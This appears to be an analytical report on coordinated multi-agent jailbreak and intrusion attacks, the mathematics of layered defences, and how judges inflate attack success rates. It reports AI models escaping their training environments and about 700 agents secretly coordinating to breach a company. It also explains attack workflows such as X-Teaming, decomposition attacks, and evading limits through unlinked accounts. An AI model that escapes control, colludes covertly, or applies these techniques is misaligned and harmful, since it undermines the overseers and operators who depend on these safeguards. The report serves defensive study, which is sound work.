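# Coordinated attacks by several specialised AI agents, and whether they overwhelm defences

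## What counts as a coordinated attack by several AI agents

In a coordinated attack by AI agents, several agents pursue one goal and adjust to each other's results. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly takes a step, reads the result, and uses tools and memory to choose the next step towards a goal. The target may be a chatbot, a group of other agents or an organisation's computer network. Researchers build teams of agents to test defences, and security companies have begun to report criminals using them.

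An attack by several AI agents is coordinated only if the agents pass on what they learn from each attempt. Suppose four agents attack a chatbot that accepts text and pictures. The operator uses one filter to check incoming messages and another to check answers before the user sees them. One agent, the planner, divides the goal into tasks and assigns them. A second writes prompts that misrepresent the purpose of the request. A third alters a picture so that the chatbot represents it differently internally, though a person might see no change. The fourth reads the responses and reports whether the goal is any closer. If the first filter blocks a message, the planner learns that the wording gave the request away. If the message gets through but the chatbot refuses, the planner learns that the wording fooled only the filter, and it can assign the next tasks accordingly.

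### The vocabulary

Not everyone uses the definition of "agent" given above. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the term has no settled definition, and applies it to any system that uses outside tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Roles within a team have clearer names. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, distinguish a planner or orchestrator, which divides the goal into subtasks; executors, which carry them out; a verifier, which only judges the results; and a refiner, which rewrites them. In the team of four, the prompt writer and the picture editor are executors, and the agent that reads the answers is a verifier. An orchestrator can be a language model or an ordinary program that hands out subtasks.

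A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, intended to redirect the agent. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a stranger's email containing hidden instructions for the recipient's email agent to gather sensitive messages and forward them. The Forum also uses the term "direct" injection for cases where the user types the malicious instruction openly, which overlaps with jailbreaking. Here, "prompt injection" refers only to the hidden kind.

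An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses internally to represent a text or a picture. Inputs that the model treats as similar have similar embeddings. The picture editor in the team of four tries to change a picture's embedding without visibly changing the picture. Defenders use embeddings too. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) deals with defences that judge an agent's message by how far its embedding is from those of harmless messages, and with attackers who deliberately keep their messages' embeddings close to the harmless ones.

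The chatbot with its two filters is a safeguard pipeline, which runs an input classifier, the model and an output classifier in sequence. A classifier is a model trained to sort material into categories, here acceptable and unacceptable. The pipeline is one form of layered defence, in which an attack must pass every safeguard to succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the older term "defence-in-depth" more widely, to safeguards spread over training, deployment and monitoring after release. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the report's picture of these safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another as long as the holes do not line up. A team of agents that reports back which safeguard stopped it is, in effect, searching for a way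 past all of them.

Most experiments measure results by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted goals that the attack achieves according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person or another model, and a lenient judge raises the ASR. Unless the experimenter reports effort separately, readers can't tell how much the attack took, because a goal achieved on the fiftieth try may count the same as one achieved on the first.

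### How much coordination is enough

Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, defines a swarm by its coordinated behaviour towards a shared objective and sets no minimum size. His example is a group of OpenAI models that, from June 2026, broke out of the closed environments where the company was training and evaluating them. He sees no malicious intent in the breakout, so on his account a swarm can do what an intruder does without anyone ordering an intrusion.

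Coordination also doesn't have to be designed. The News International's *700 OpenAI agents secretly teamed up to hack rival* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the July 2026 breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents organised themselves through a channel nobody had built for them, in a test meant to give them no way to communicate.

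The opposite case looks more like a team but fits the definition less well. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports findings by the security company Acronis about one person who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Some agents wrote code, others scanned websites, and others carried out the attacks. Acronis describes them as working together, but they did not interact, and the operator aligned their work. Any adjustment went through a human, so the case is at the edge of the definition, if not outside it, and the number of agents in a headline is not enough to tell whether an attack qualifies.

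### Three settings under one name

The phrase "multi-agent attack" covers at least three situations, and results from one do not carry over to the others without further argument.

In the opening example, many agents attack one model. The attacker controls the whole team and succeeds if the model gives an answer that it and its filters should have withheld. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, uses "heterogeneous attacks" for teams whose members have complementary abilities and each look safe alone. His example comes from work by Jones and colleagues, who paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker, jailbroken one. The capable model did the difficult parts that looked innocent, and the weaker model did the parts that the capable one would have refused. This is a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into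 parts that each look harmless. The capable model is both a member of the team and a target, because the attack uses its work while trying to get around its safeguards.

Malicious agents can also sit inside a group of agents that otherwise cooperate, for example to answer a question together. The attacker controls only some members and succeeds if the group reaches the wrong conclusion or takes the wrong action. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, models collusion by altering the standing instructions of one or more members so that they work towards the attacker's goal, while the others stay honest but open to persuasion. This is a loose threshold for collusion, since a single altered agent meets it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes a more useful distinction, in a system of six agents. In its "seeded" attack, a single compromised agent plants false claims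 in the first round of discussion. In its "coordinated" attack, two compromised agents make false claims that support each other, so they appear to agree independently.

Other teams of agents break into computer networks. They have to deal with passwords, software flaws and intrusion detection. A model's willingness to answer matters mainly on the attacker's side, because the attacker's own agents may refuse to do the work. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) describes an experimental team of this kind with specialised roles. Outside the laboratory, NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports an operation, investigated by the company TrendAI, whose 44 agents covered the stages from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. NDTV cautions that the role of human operators varies between campaigns.

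Titles and terminology make it easy to confuse attacks by several agents with attacks on systems of agents. In *Agents Under Siege* (2025), "multi-agent" describes the target. The method spreads adversarial prompts through a network of agents to reach one that outsiders cannot address directly. *AgentLeak* (2026) uses "coordination attacks" to mean attacks that exploit trust between agents, for instance by tricking one into delegating sensitive data to another. A lone attacker can carry out either of these attacks. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the security of agents from the use of agents for offensive cyberattacks, and the same distinction is useful when reading any claim about what "multi-agent attacks" achieve.

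### What "real time" means

In this report, an attack runs in real time if the agents change course during it in response to what the target does. Agents that revise their plan after every refusal are attacking in real time even if the attack takes three days. Sending a thousand prepared messages in a second does not count, because the agents are not adapting to the target.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) models an attack as a game with a fixed number of turns. In each turn, the attacker sends a prompt and the defender answers or refuses. The attacker may consult the entire exchange so far before choosing the next prompt. An "open-loop" attacker instead sends a fixed sequence of prompts regardless of the replies.

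Security researchers use a separate term, adaptive, for an attack that its designer built or adjusted to work against a particular defence. The designer can do this entirely in advance. For example, someone who studies a filter for a month and then sends one prepared message has made an adaptive attack without adjusting anything in real time.

Agents attacking as a team can adjust both to the target and to each other. Schroeder de Witt is referring to the second when he describes fleets of cyber-agents that coordinate in real time to probe a network. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) gives an example from inside a cooperating group. In each round, a judging model rates how persuasive the malicious agents' case has been so far. The next malicious agent then endorses the case if it is strong, to suggest a consensus,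 or brings a new argument if it is weak.

An attack does not always need to adjust in real time. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender who sees only the current message cannot, in general, both block every harmful sequence and stay useful to honest users, even when the attacker ignores every reply. The defender's memory matters as much as the attacker's ability to adapt. This explains the interest in stateful monitors, which keep a record of earlier requests and use it to judge new ones.

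### Two claims that need different evidence

The claim that coordinated attacks "work better" can mean two things, and either can be true without the other. It can mean that a team achieves more than a single attacker would with the same effort, or that a team gets through defences that stop any single attacker.

Testing the claim about effort requires giving the team and the single agent the same number of queries, tokens (the word fragments by which developers meter a model's use) or hours. The comparison has to name the unit, because the choice can decide the result. Fetterman quotes a rough example from Noam Brown of OpenAI, in which four agents solve a problem in half the time that one would need. The four agents do twice as much work in total, so the team wins if effort is measured in hours but loses if it is measured in tokens. *When LLMs Team Up* compares its team with single agents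 that have access to the same tools, which rules out better tools as the explanation for the team's results but does not by itself fix the number of tokens.

Testing whether teams of agents can overwhelm defences that hold against a single agent requires a comparison with a strong single attacker. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lone agent achieves 40 of 100 goals against a chatbot and a team achieves 60 with the same number of queries. The team is more efficient, but the defence was already failing against the lone agent. If instead the lone agent achieves no goals in 10,000 queries and the team achieves five in 50,000, the result doesn't show that only a team can break the defence, because the lone agent might also have succeeded with another 40,000 queries or a better model.

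La Malfa and colleagues show that a fully coordinated team is equivalent to a single attacker who has all the team's options at once. If agent *j* can choose from a set of message fragments *X<sub>j</sub>*, the single attacker chooses from the product *X*<sub>1</sub> × … × *X<sub>m</sub>*, which contains every combination of one fragment per agent. Against any fixed defender, the team and the single attacker can produce the same exchanges, with the same probabilities of harm.

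The equivalence between several agents and a single attacker with all their options depends on the agents sharing a goal, the history of the exchange and a common signal to coordinate their choices. Suppose two agents must send fragments A and B between them without letting the defender predict who sends which. With a shared coin toss, they can swap roles at random and always send one of each. If each tosses its own coin, they send the same fragment half the time. If they fix the roles beforehand, the defender can predict them. Agents without a shared signal are therefore weaker than the single attacker, so a defence that is safe against that attacker is also safe against them.

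In that idealised game, a single attacker with the same budget as a team does equally well, because it can send as much in each turn as the whole team would. Any advantage a real team has must then come from the limits of real agents. One model may lack a skill that another has, refuse part of the work, lose track of a long exchange, or run out of time. The pair of models that Jones and colleagues tested fits this explanation, since one supplied the ability and the other the willingness. A team's success does not show that coordination was the cause unless the experiment also identifies which of these limits the team overcame.

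### Two senses of "overwhelm"

People who say that agent teams will overwhelm defences may mean that an attack gets past every safeguard in its way, or that the attackers produce more activity than monitors or human reviewers can examine. Schroeder de Witt uses the term "swarm attacks" for both. He compares them with distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many weak machines flood a website with traffic until it fails. He also describes swarms whose members each collect a harmless-looking piece of information that becomes sensitive once someone combines the pieces. Unlike flooding, which depends on volume, this kind of collection can succeed with very little traffic, and may work better that way.

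The two failures need different measurements. ASR measures the first, whether an attack produced the forbidden answer, the wrong decision or the stolen file. It barely measures the second. A pipeline might block all of a million attempts, for an ASR of zero, and still leave its operators with so many alerts that they miss an intruder elsewhere. Measuring this second failure would require knowing what share of the activity anyone examined and how long that took.

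Reviewers can fall behind even when no one is attacking. The Frontier Model Forum observes that when agents work in parallel, share context and influence one another, it is already impractical for a person to check each output. It adds that users may click through approval requests.

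## The arithmetic of combining attackers and layering defences

How much a team gains over a lone attacker depends on whether its members succeed on the same tasks. Write *p<sub>i</sub>* for the share of tasks on which attacker *i* succeeds. If the successes are independent, so that knowing how one attacker did doesn't help to predict the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*), or 1 − Π(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) for short,

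because the team fails only when every member fails. Whatever the overlap, the figure is at least the largest *p<sub>i</sub>*, since the team succeeds whenever its best member does. It is at most the sum of the *p<sub>i</sub>*, which the team reaches only if no two members succeed on the same task.

Suppose three specialists each succeed on 20% of tasks. If their successes are independent, the team succeeds on 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. If they all succeed on the same tasks, the team stays at 20%. If they never succeed on the same task, it reaches 60%. The team's success rate therefore depends on how much the specialists' successes overlap, as well as on their individual rates.

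The sum of the attackers' success rates is an upper limit on their combined success rate only when they make separate attempts. If specialists merge their techniques into one message, they create a new attack, whose success rate may be higher than the sum or lower than that of any of the individual techniques. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026) tests all 132 ordered pairs of twelve prompt-rewriting techniques, and counts a pair as an improvement only if it succeeds more often than either technique alone. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a minority of the pairs met that standard.

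### One attacker with several tries

A lone attacker can also try three times. If θ is the chance that a single try succeeds on a particular task, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds on it is 1 − (1 − θ)<sup>*N*</sup>. The attack success rate (ASR) after *N* tries is the average of this over all tasks. If θ is 20% on every task, three tries reach 48.8%, the same as the three independent specialists. If θ is 40% on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the average success rate for one try is still 20%, but three tries reach only 39.2%. An attacker who always succeeds on a fifth of the tasks and never on the others gains nothing from trying again. Specialists therefore improve on a lone attacker with the same number of tries only where their failures overlap less than the failures of that attacker's repeated tries.

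Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, makes this more exact. If tries on the same task are independent, a team of three with one try each fails no more often than the geometric mean of the failure rates its members would have with three tries each. Roughly, a mixed team does at least as well as a typical member given all three tries, but it can still do worse than its best member given all three. An experiment that compares a team with its average member therefore overstates the benefit of a mixed team.

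Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) published figures in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that allow the comparison at equal effort. They used PAIR, an attack in which one model rewrites its prompt after each reply from the target, and gave the attacking model three alternative sets of instructions. They tried each variant on 100 harmful requests against two small open models.

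| Target | Three variants, one query each | The same, if independent | One variant, three queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 48.9% | 53%, 55% or 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66% | 67.7% | 61%, 64% or 75% |

Together, the variants succeeded almost exactly as often as independent attackers would, which is about as much diversity as a team could hope for without planning it. Yet on Mistral every variant did better with three queries to itself than the three did together with one query each, and on Qwen the strongest variant did. A lone attacker could read the replies to its earlier queries before sending the next, and that seems to have helped at least as much as two fresh approaches. Differences of a few points on 100 requests could be chance, and all the variants ran on the same attacking model, so agents with more varied skills might do better. With three queries per variant, nine in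 all, the combined figures rose to 88% and 93%, but Maple and colleagues didn't give any single variant nine queries.

Specialised attacks can add more when the collection of attacks is wider. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports on eleven attacks against models that take images as well as text. With a filter in place, the strongest attack alone achieved 53–73% of what all eleven achieved together, and four to six of them each broke something that no other did. Repetition may explain part of the gap, because the combined figure counts the attempts of all eleven.

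### How far repetition alone goes

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that uses no specialism. A program resent the same request with small random changes until the reply was harmful or it reached the limit on tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 requests when asked once in plain words, to 41% within 100 altered tries, and to 78% within 10,000. At 500 tries on three leading models, altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the same request resent unchanged.

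The requests must have differed greatly in difficulty, because 22% of them still failed after 10,000 tries. If each had the same chance of succeeding per try, the 41% success rate after 100 tries would have risen to practically 100%. Hughes and colleagues also found that the order of difficulty was similar across target models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8 (1 would mean the same order). They didn't test whether the order is also similar across kinds of attacker. If it is, the members of a team will tend to fail on the same hard requests.

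Later work has revised the curve more than the basic finding. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, in which −log(ASR) shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−*b*</sup> for a fixed *b*. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent is not fixed. Biroli's model gives each request its own level of difficulty and averages the ASR across requests. Fitted to results from at most 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted the results at 10,000 for open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. It implies that failed attacks become rarer faster than a fixed power law predicts, so ASR forecasts based on few attempts would be too low. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models that ended with high ASRs.

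Every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that resending unchanged requests scored 100% when the judge checked only for expressions of refusal, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% on an informal manual review. Even a judge that wrongly passes only 1% of harmless answers would record a false success on 63% of tasks after 100 attempts, if its errors were independent. A team that makes more attempts than a single attacker gets more of these false successes, so a fair comparison has to give both the same number of attempts and the same judge.

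### Layers that fail together

If layer *i* of a defence misses a share *m<sub>i</sub>* of attacks and the layers fail independently, an attack passes them all with probability Π *m<sub>i</sub>*. Three layers that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten techniques that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion, if they are independent.

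Shared weaknesses quickly raise the combined miss rate. Suppose 5% of attacks exploit a blind spot all three layers share, such as a language none of them handles well. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The three together now miss 5% + 95% × 0.053³, or about 5.01%, which is fifty times the 0.1% they would miss if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would leave the combined rate above 5%. The combined rate can't exceed the smallest *m<sub>i</sub>*, here 10%, which it reaches when the layers all miss exactly the same attacks. An attacker who finds the blind spot can get every attack through by sending only attacks that exploit it.

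Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on defences that check an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. The test set included 560 actions that the defences should have blocked. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. If these misses were independent, both layers would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence predicts a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%. Yang converts these results to a number of independent layers, ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate ones. The two judges equalled about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear benefit.

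These were fixed test cases, and nobody was adapting attacks to the defences. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they hadn't been written for, so a layer can be weak even if it fails differently from the others. The results for judges fit a wider pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote of five gained less than half of the reliability that independence would have allowed. Attackers who combine several models would probably see some of the same overlap in failures.

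Repeated attempts help an attacker less when a layer's errors are concentrated on the same few requests. Zhang and colleagues compared two defences for the same small open model. SAGE, which has the model assess a request and answer it in a single step, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet 100 tries broke SAGE on 12 of 100 requests and the classifier on only 10. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, those figures would have been 18 and 99. The classifier kept missing the same few requests, so most of the extra tries were wasted. SAGE makes a new judgement on each try, which is why Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping screening separate from answering.

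### A specialist for each layer

An attacker who improves against every layer at once gains a lot, because the chances of passing independent layers multiply. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, a generalist's message has a 0.1% chance of passing all of them, and 100 tries raise the chance that at least one gets through to about 9.5%. If three specialists each raise the chance of passing one layer from 10% to 50%, a single message with all three improvements gets through 12.5% of the time. In general, *N* tries multiply a small chance of success by at most *N*, while raising the chance of passing each of *n* layers by a factor of *k* multiplies the chance of passing them all by *k<sup>n</sup>*, here 5³ = 125.

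Finding the improvements also takes tries. If each specialist needs 50, the team has used 150 before it sends its first combined message, and a generalist would have had a 13.9% chance of success by then. The team does better than a generalist if it can reuse the improvements. Assuming independent tries, ten combined messages would give it a 74% chance of at least one success, compared with 15% for a generalist who has sent 160 messages.

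The argument's weakest assumption is that all three improvements still work when combined in one message. A disguise that gets a request past the input filter may also make it unintelligible to the model, and the results for pairs of techniques suggest that such interference is common. The argument also doesn't strictly need three agents, since one attacker who can tell which layer stopped it could make the improvements in stages.

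### Why an ideal team equals one attacker

In a proof from October 2026, La Malfa and colleagues showed that a fully coordinated team is equivalent to one attacker who can send all its prompts, by translating each into the other. In the first direction, the team's members share a random signal. For each value of the signal, multiplying the members' probabilities gives the chance of every combined message, and averaging over the signal gives one overall distribution from which a single attacker can draw its messages. In the other direction, the shared signal is the entire message that the single attacker would have sent, and each member sends its own part of it.

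The defender doesn't see who sent which part, so its replies have the same probabilities in both cases. This is true whether it remembers the whole exchange or only the latest message, as long as it sees the same thing in each case.

No real model has every skill that the proof assumes the single attacker has, so a specialist can still fill a gap. Each member of a team can also track a shorter record of past attempts. Working in parallel doesn't reduce the number of queries, but it saves time, which matters if the defender will soon repair a weakness.

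Spreading an attack across several accounts can also limit what the defender sees. Suppose a service closes an account after ten blocked messages, and each message has a 0.5% chance of success. A single account has a 4.9% chance of succeeding before it closes. With thirty accounts that the service can't link, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. However, one attacker with thirty accounts would do just as well, so the advantage comes from the number of accounts, not the number of agents.

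### What coordination costs

Teams also have a disadvantage, because their agents have to send each other messages, which can lose information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require several linked steps, giving both the same budget of reasoning tokens. Across three model families, single agents matched or beat the teams. The suggested explanation, from information theory, is that a message an agent writes from its notes can't contain more information about the problem than the notes did, and usually contains less. If each handover preserves the necessary details 95% of the time, four handovers preserve them 81% of the time.

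Coordination also uses tokens that could have gone into the work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues with matched average budgets of about 4,800 reasoning tokens, in which a single agent took 7.2 turns and a centrally directed team took 27.7. The single agent therefore had roughly 670 tokens per turn and the team 170. The paper's own protocol sets a ceiling for the whole system and counts messages between agents toward it, as a fair test of attack teams would need to do. Raw token totals can mislead in either direction. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams because they had been given more demanding tasks.

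How much a team gets from its tokens also depends on its design, especially when tokens are scarce. *AgentBalance* (2025) describes a method that picks a team's models before deciding how they communicate. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the method scored 71.9 at the smallest token budget, while two other multi-agent designs scored about 62. At the largest budget, it led another multi-agent design by about one point. But none of these experiments involved attacks, and an attacker's tasks may be easier or harder to divide cleanly than exam questions.

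Coordination can cancel out the gains from diversity because it leaves a team with fewer tries. Suppose a team spends 40% of its tokens on coordination, so a lone attacker with the same token budget gets five tries for the team's three, and each try has an average success rate of 20%. If the lone attacker has a 20% chance on every task, it reaches 67%, which beats the 60% that three specialists would reach even if they never succeeded on the same task. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and none on the others, it reaches 46%, slightly below the 48.8% for three independent specialists.

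## How teams of agents attack a chatbot, and which parts do the work

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of four agents that attacks a chatbot over several turns of conversation. A planner writes plans for reaching a harmful goal, and an attacker talks to the target. A verifier scores each reply, and an optimiser rewrites the attacker's message when the score falls. GPT-4o plans and verifies, while Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model, attacks and optimises. Because only two models fill the four roles, the team has little variety of underlying skill. If it does better than a lone attacker, the likely reasons are how it divides the work and how many attempts it makes.

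### What passes between the four roles

The planner writes up to 50 plans for each goal, in batches of ten. It sees its earlier batches, so it can avoid repeating itself. Each plan gives the attacker a character to play, a setting in which the questions seem reasonable, and a route from harmless topics to the goal. The attacker then writes one message at a time, based on the conversation and scores so far and the current stage of the plan. The verifier scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance), and the attack counts as a success if any reply scores 5.

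If the score stays the same or rises, the attacker moves on to the next stage of the plan. If it falls, the optimiser uses the verifier's feedback to revise the message, and the team tries again a limited number of times. If the plan runs out before the conversation reaches its turn limit, the planner extends the plan based on the target's replies.

The optimiser starts only when the score falls, so a conversation that scores 1 on every turn never triggers it, and the attacker continues with a plan that the target keeps refusing. The loop also depends heavily on the verifier. If the verifier scores a reply too high, the attacker may follow a useless line of questioning, or the team may stop before the attack has succeeded.

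Attacks may also become less effective when conversations run too long. With ten plans and no optimiser, the ASR rose from 19.5% at two turns to 92.7% at eight, then fell to 87.8% at ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that both sides lose track of long conversations. However, every percentage in these tests is a multiple of 1/41, so the test set apparently had 41 requests, and the drop amounts to two of them.

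### The success rates of 2025

X-Teaming's main results come from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The team of agents succeeded on 94.3% of them against GPT-4o, 98.1% against DeepSeek V3, 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 85% against two Llama 3 models. It reached 67.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only when allowed more plans, turns and revisions. Developers have since replaced all these targets with newer models. GPT-4o was both the verifier and the main judge, so the team was optimising for the score that decided whether it had succeeded. GPT-4o agreed with HarmBench's own classifier on 84.5% of results and with another safety classifier on 69%.

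In a test against a Llama model trained to resist attacks of this kind, adding more plans seems to have helped about as much as adding the optimiser. Ten plans without the optimiser succeeded on 70.7% of requests. Forty plans without it succeeded on 97.6%, as did ten plans with the optimiser making up to two revisions per message. Rahman and colleagues also report that successful conversations took about four turns and a few thousand tokens. Those figures understate the effort because they exclude the failed plans and the text that the agents wrote for one another.

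The allowance also affects measurements of defences. Rahman and colleagues trained another Llama model on 14,000 of the team's conversations, with refusals in place of the harmful answers. They report X-Teaming's ASR against the trained model as 22.6% in the text but 52.2% in a table, which notes that the team had its full allowance. The lower figure presumably comes from a smaller allowance.

### What the judge adds or takes away

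Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared two kinds of automated judge with human labels. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught only 6–65% of the harmful replies, though 81–94% of the replies they flagged were harmful.

Because of these error rates, the same attack can get very different scores from different judges. The reported ASR is the true ASR times recall (the share of harmful replies that the judge catches), divided by precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful). Suppose a target gave harmful answers to half of all requests. At the rates Gao measured, the classifier would give an ASR of about 58%, and a chat model might give anything from 3% to 40%.

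A judge that does well on ordinary harmful text may do badly on text produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy varied with the combination of attack and target model, and that individual judges' scores were not consistently related to human assessments. Comparisons between attacks are therefore unreliable if each attack has its own judge, and the problem gets worse when an attack uses the judge's scores to choose its next message.

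### Five attacks on the same terms

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks to run them under the same conditions. Each attack consists of five interchangeable modules. The strategy sets the conversation's general direction, and prompt generation writes the messages. The evaluation function scores the replies, refinement revises failed messages, and flow control determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

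X-Teaming is one of the five attacks. Of the other four, Crescendo follows a fixed strategy of gradual escalation, with one model writing each message after reading the reply to the last. Chain of Attack prepares a sequence of messages that move closer to the harmful goal. Foot-In-The-Door starts with small requests and builds on the target's earlier compliance. ActorBreaker builds its conversations around "actors" connected with the goal and switches to another actor when one fails.

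The researchers tested these attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. They first ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared the verdict of each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for two of the targets.

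| Attack | GPT-4o: own budget, own judge | GPT-4o: ten exchanges, own judge | GPT-4o: ten exchanges, three judges | GPT-5: own budget, own judge | GPT-5: ten exchanges, own judge | GPT-5: ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
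| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |

When the attacks were run under their original conditions, Chain of Attack came first against both GPT-4o and GPT-5, while Crescendo came fourth against GPT-4o and last against GPT-5. When they all had the same budget and all three judges were used, Crescendo came first and X-Teaming second against GPT-4o and both Llama models. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming came first and Crescendo second.

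Some attacks owed their high scores to long searches and others to lenient judges. ActorBreaker lost 34 points against GPT-4o when it could no longer switch actors and keep trying. Foot-In-The-Door lost only 7.5 points with a smaller search budget but more than 60 when all three judges had to agree. Chain of Attack's judge, which was also lenient, accepted less than half of the successes that Foot-In-The-Door's own judge had counted. Requiring all three judges to agree has its own bias, because it drops a real success if any one judge misses it. Because of this bias, and because all three judges were language models, the new ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

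Results from different papers can differ by even more. The X-Teaming paper lists Chain of Attack's success rate against GPT-4o as 17.5%, compared with 92.5% in *MT-JailBench* when Chain of Attack's own judge scored it. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares many attacks on 20 models, reports 47.5% for X-Teaming against Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang, Wei and colleagues report 0.63%, or one request in 159. The two tests used different judges, budgets and attacking models, and the published figures don't show how much each difference mattered.

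*OpenRT* also offers a simple check on whether having several agents matters in itself. Against GPT-5.2, the multi-agent label did not predict which attacks would work. The four attacks that Wang and colleagues class as multi-agent scored 99%, 75.5%, 0.5% and 0.5%, while Mousetrap, which uses a single message and no team, scored 97.5%.

### Which modules do the work

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested what made the better attacks succeed by starting with Crescendo and swapping in modules from the other attacks one at a time, keeping the budget and judges the same. Prompt generation mattered most. The attack success rate fell sharply when they replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's. Better refinement and flow control brought moderate gains.

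Crescendo and X-Teaming both write each message after reading the target's last reply. The other three attacks prepare their messages in advance and adjust them only when something goes wrong. The researchers suggest that reacting to the replies explains the difference, which is plausible, though the attacks also differ in other ways. The researchers tested swaps along only one path, starting from Crescendo, so a module that worked badly there might do better when combined with other modules.

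The remaining component is the planner, which X-Teaming uses to supply many different strategies, whereas Crescendo has only one. The researchers gave both attacks X-Teaming's refinement and flow control and ran each up to 15 times, dropping a request once it had succeeded. X-Teaming used a new plan on every run, while Crescendo repeated the same instructions and relied on chance variation in what its model wrote. Crescendo did well within the first few runs and X-Teaming improved more slowly, but they ended with about the same success rate.

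Repeating one strategy can work because a language model's output is partly random. The same instructions produce different opening messages, which draw different replies, and each later message builds on those replies. Two runs can therefore become very different conversations without anyone planning it.

The variety that the planner adds also seems to fade during the conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues measured how similar the messages from different runs were, on a scale where 1 is the most alike. Against Llama-3-70B, X-Teaming's opening messages scored 0.756 and Crescendo's 0.784, so the plans made the openings slightly more varied. Averaged over all turns, both attacks scored 0.784. The researchers suggest that the conversations converge because they all have the same harmful goal. Such similar conversations probably fail on many of the same requests, which would explain why the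 new plans gained so little over repetition.

### Better parts or more agents

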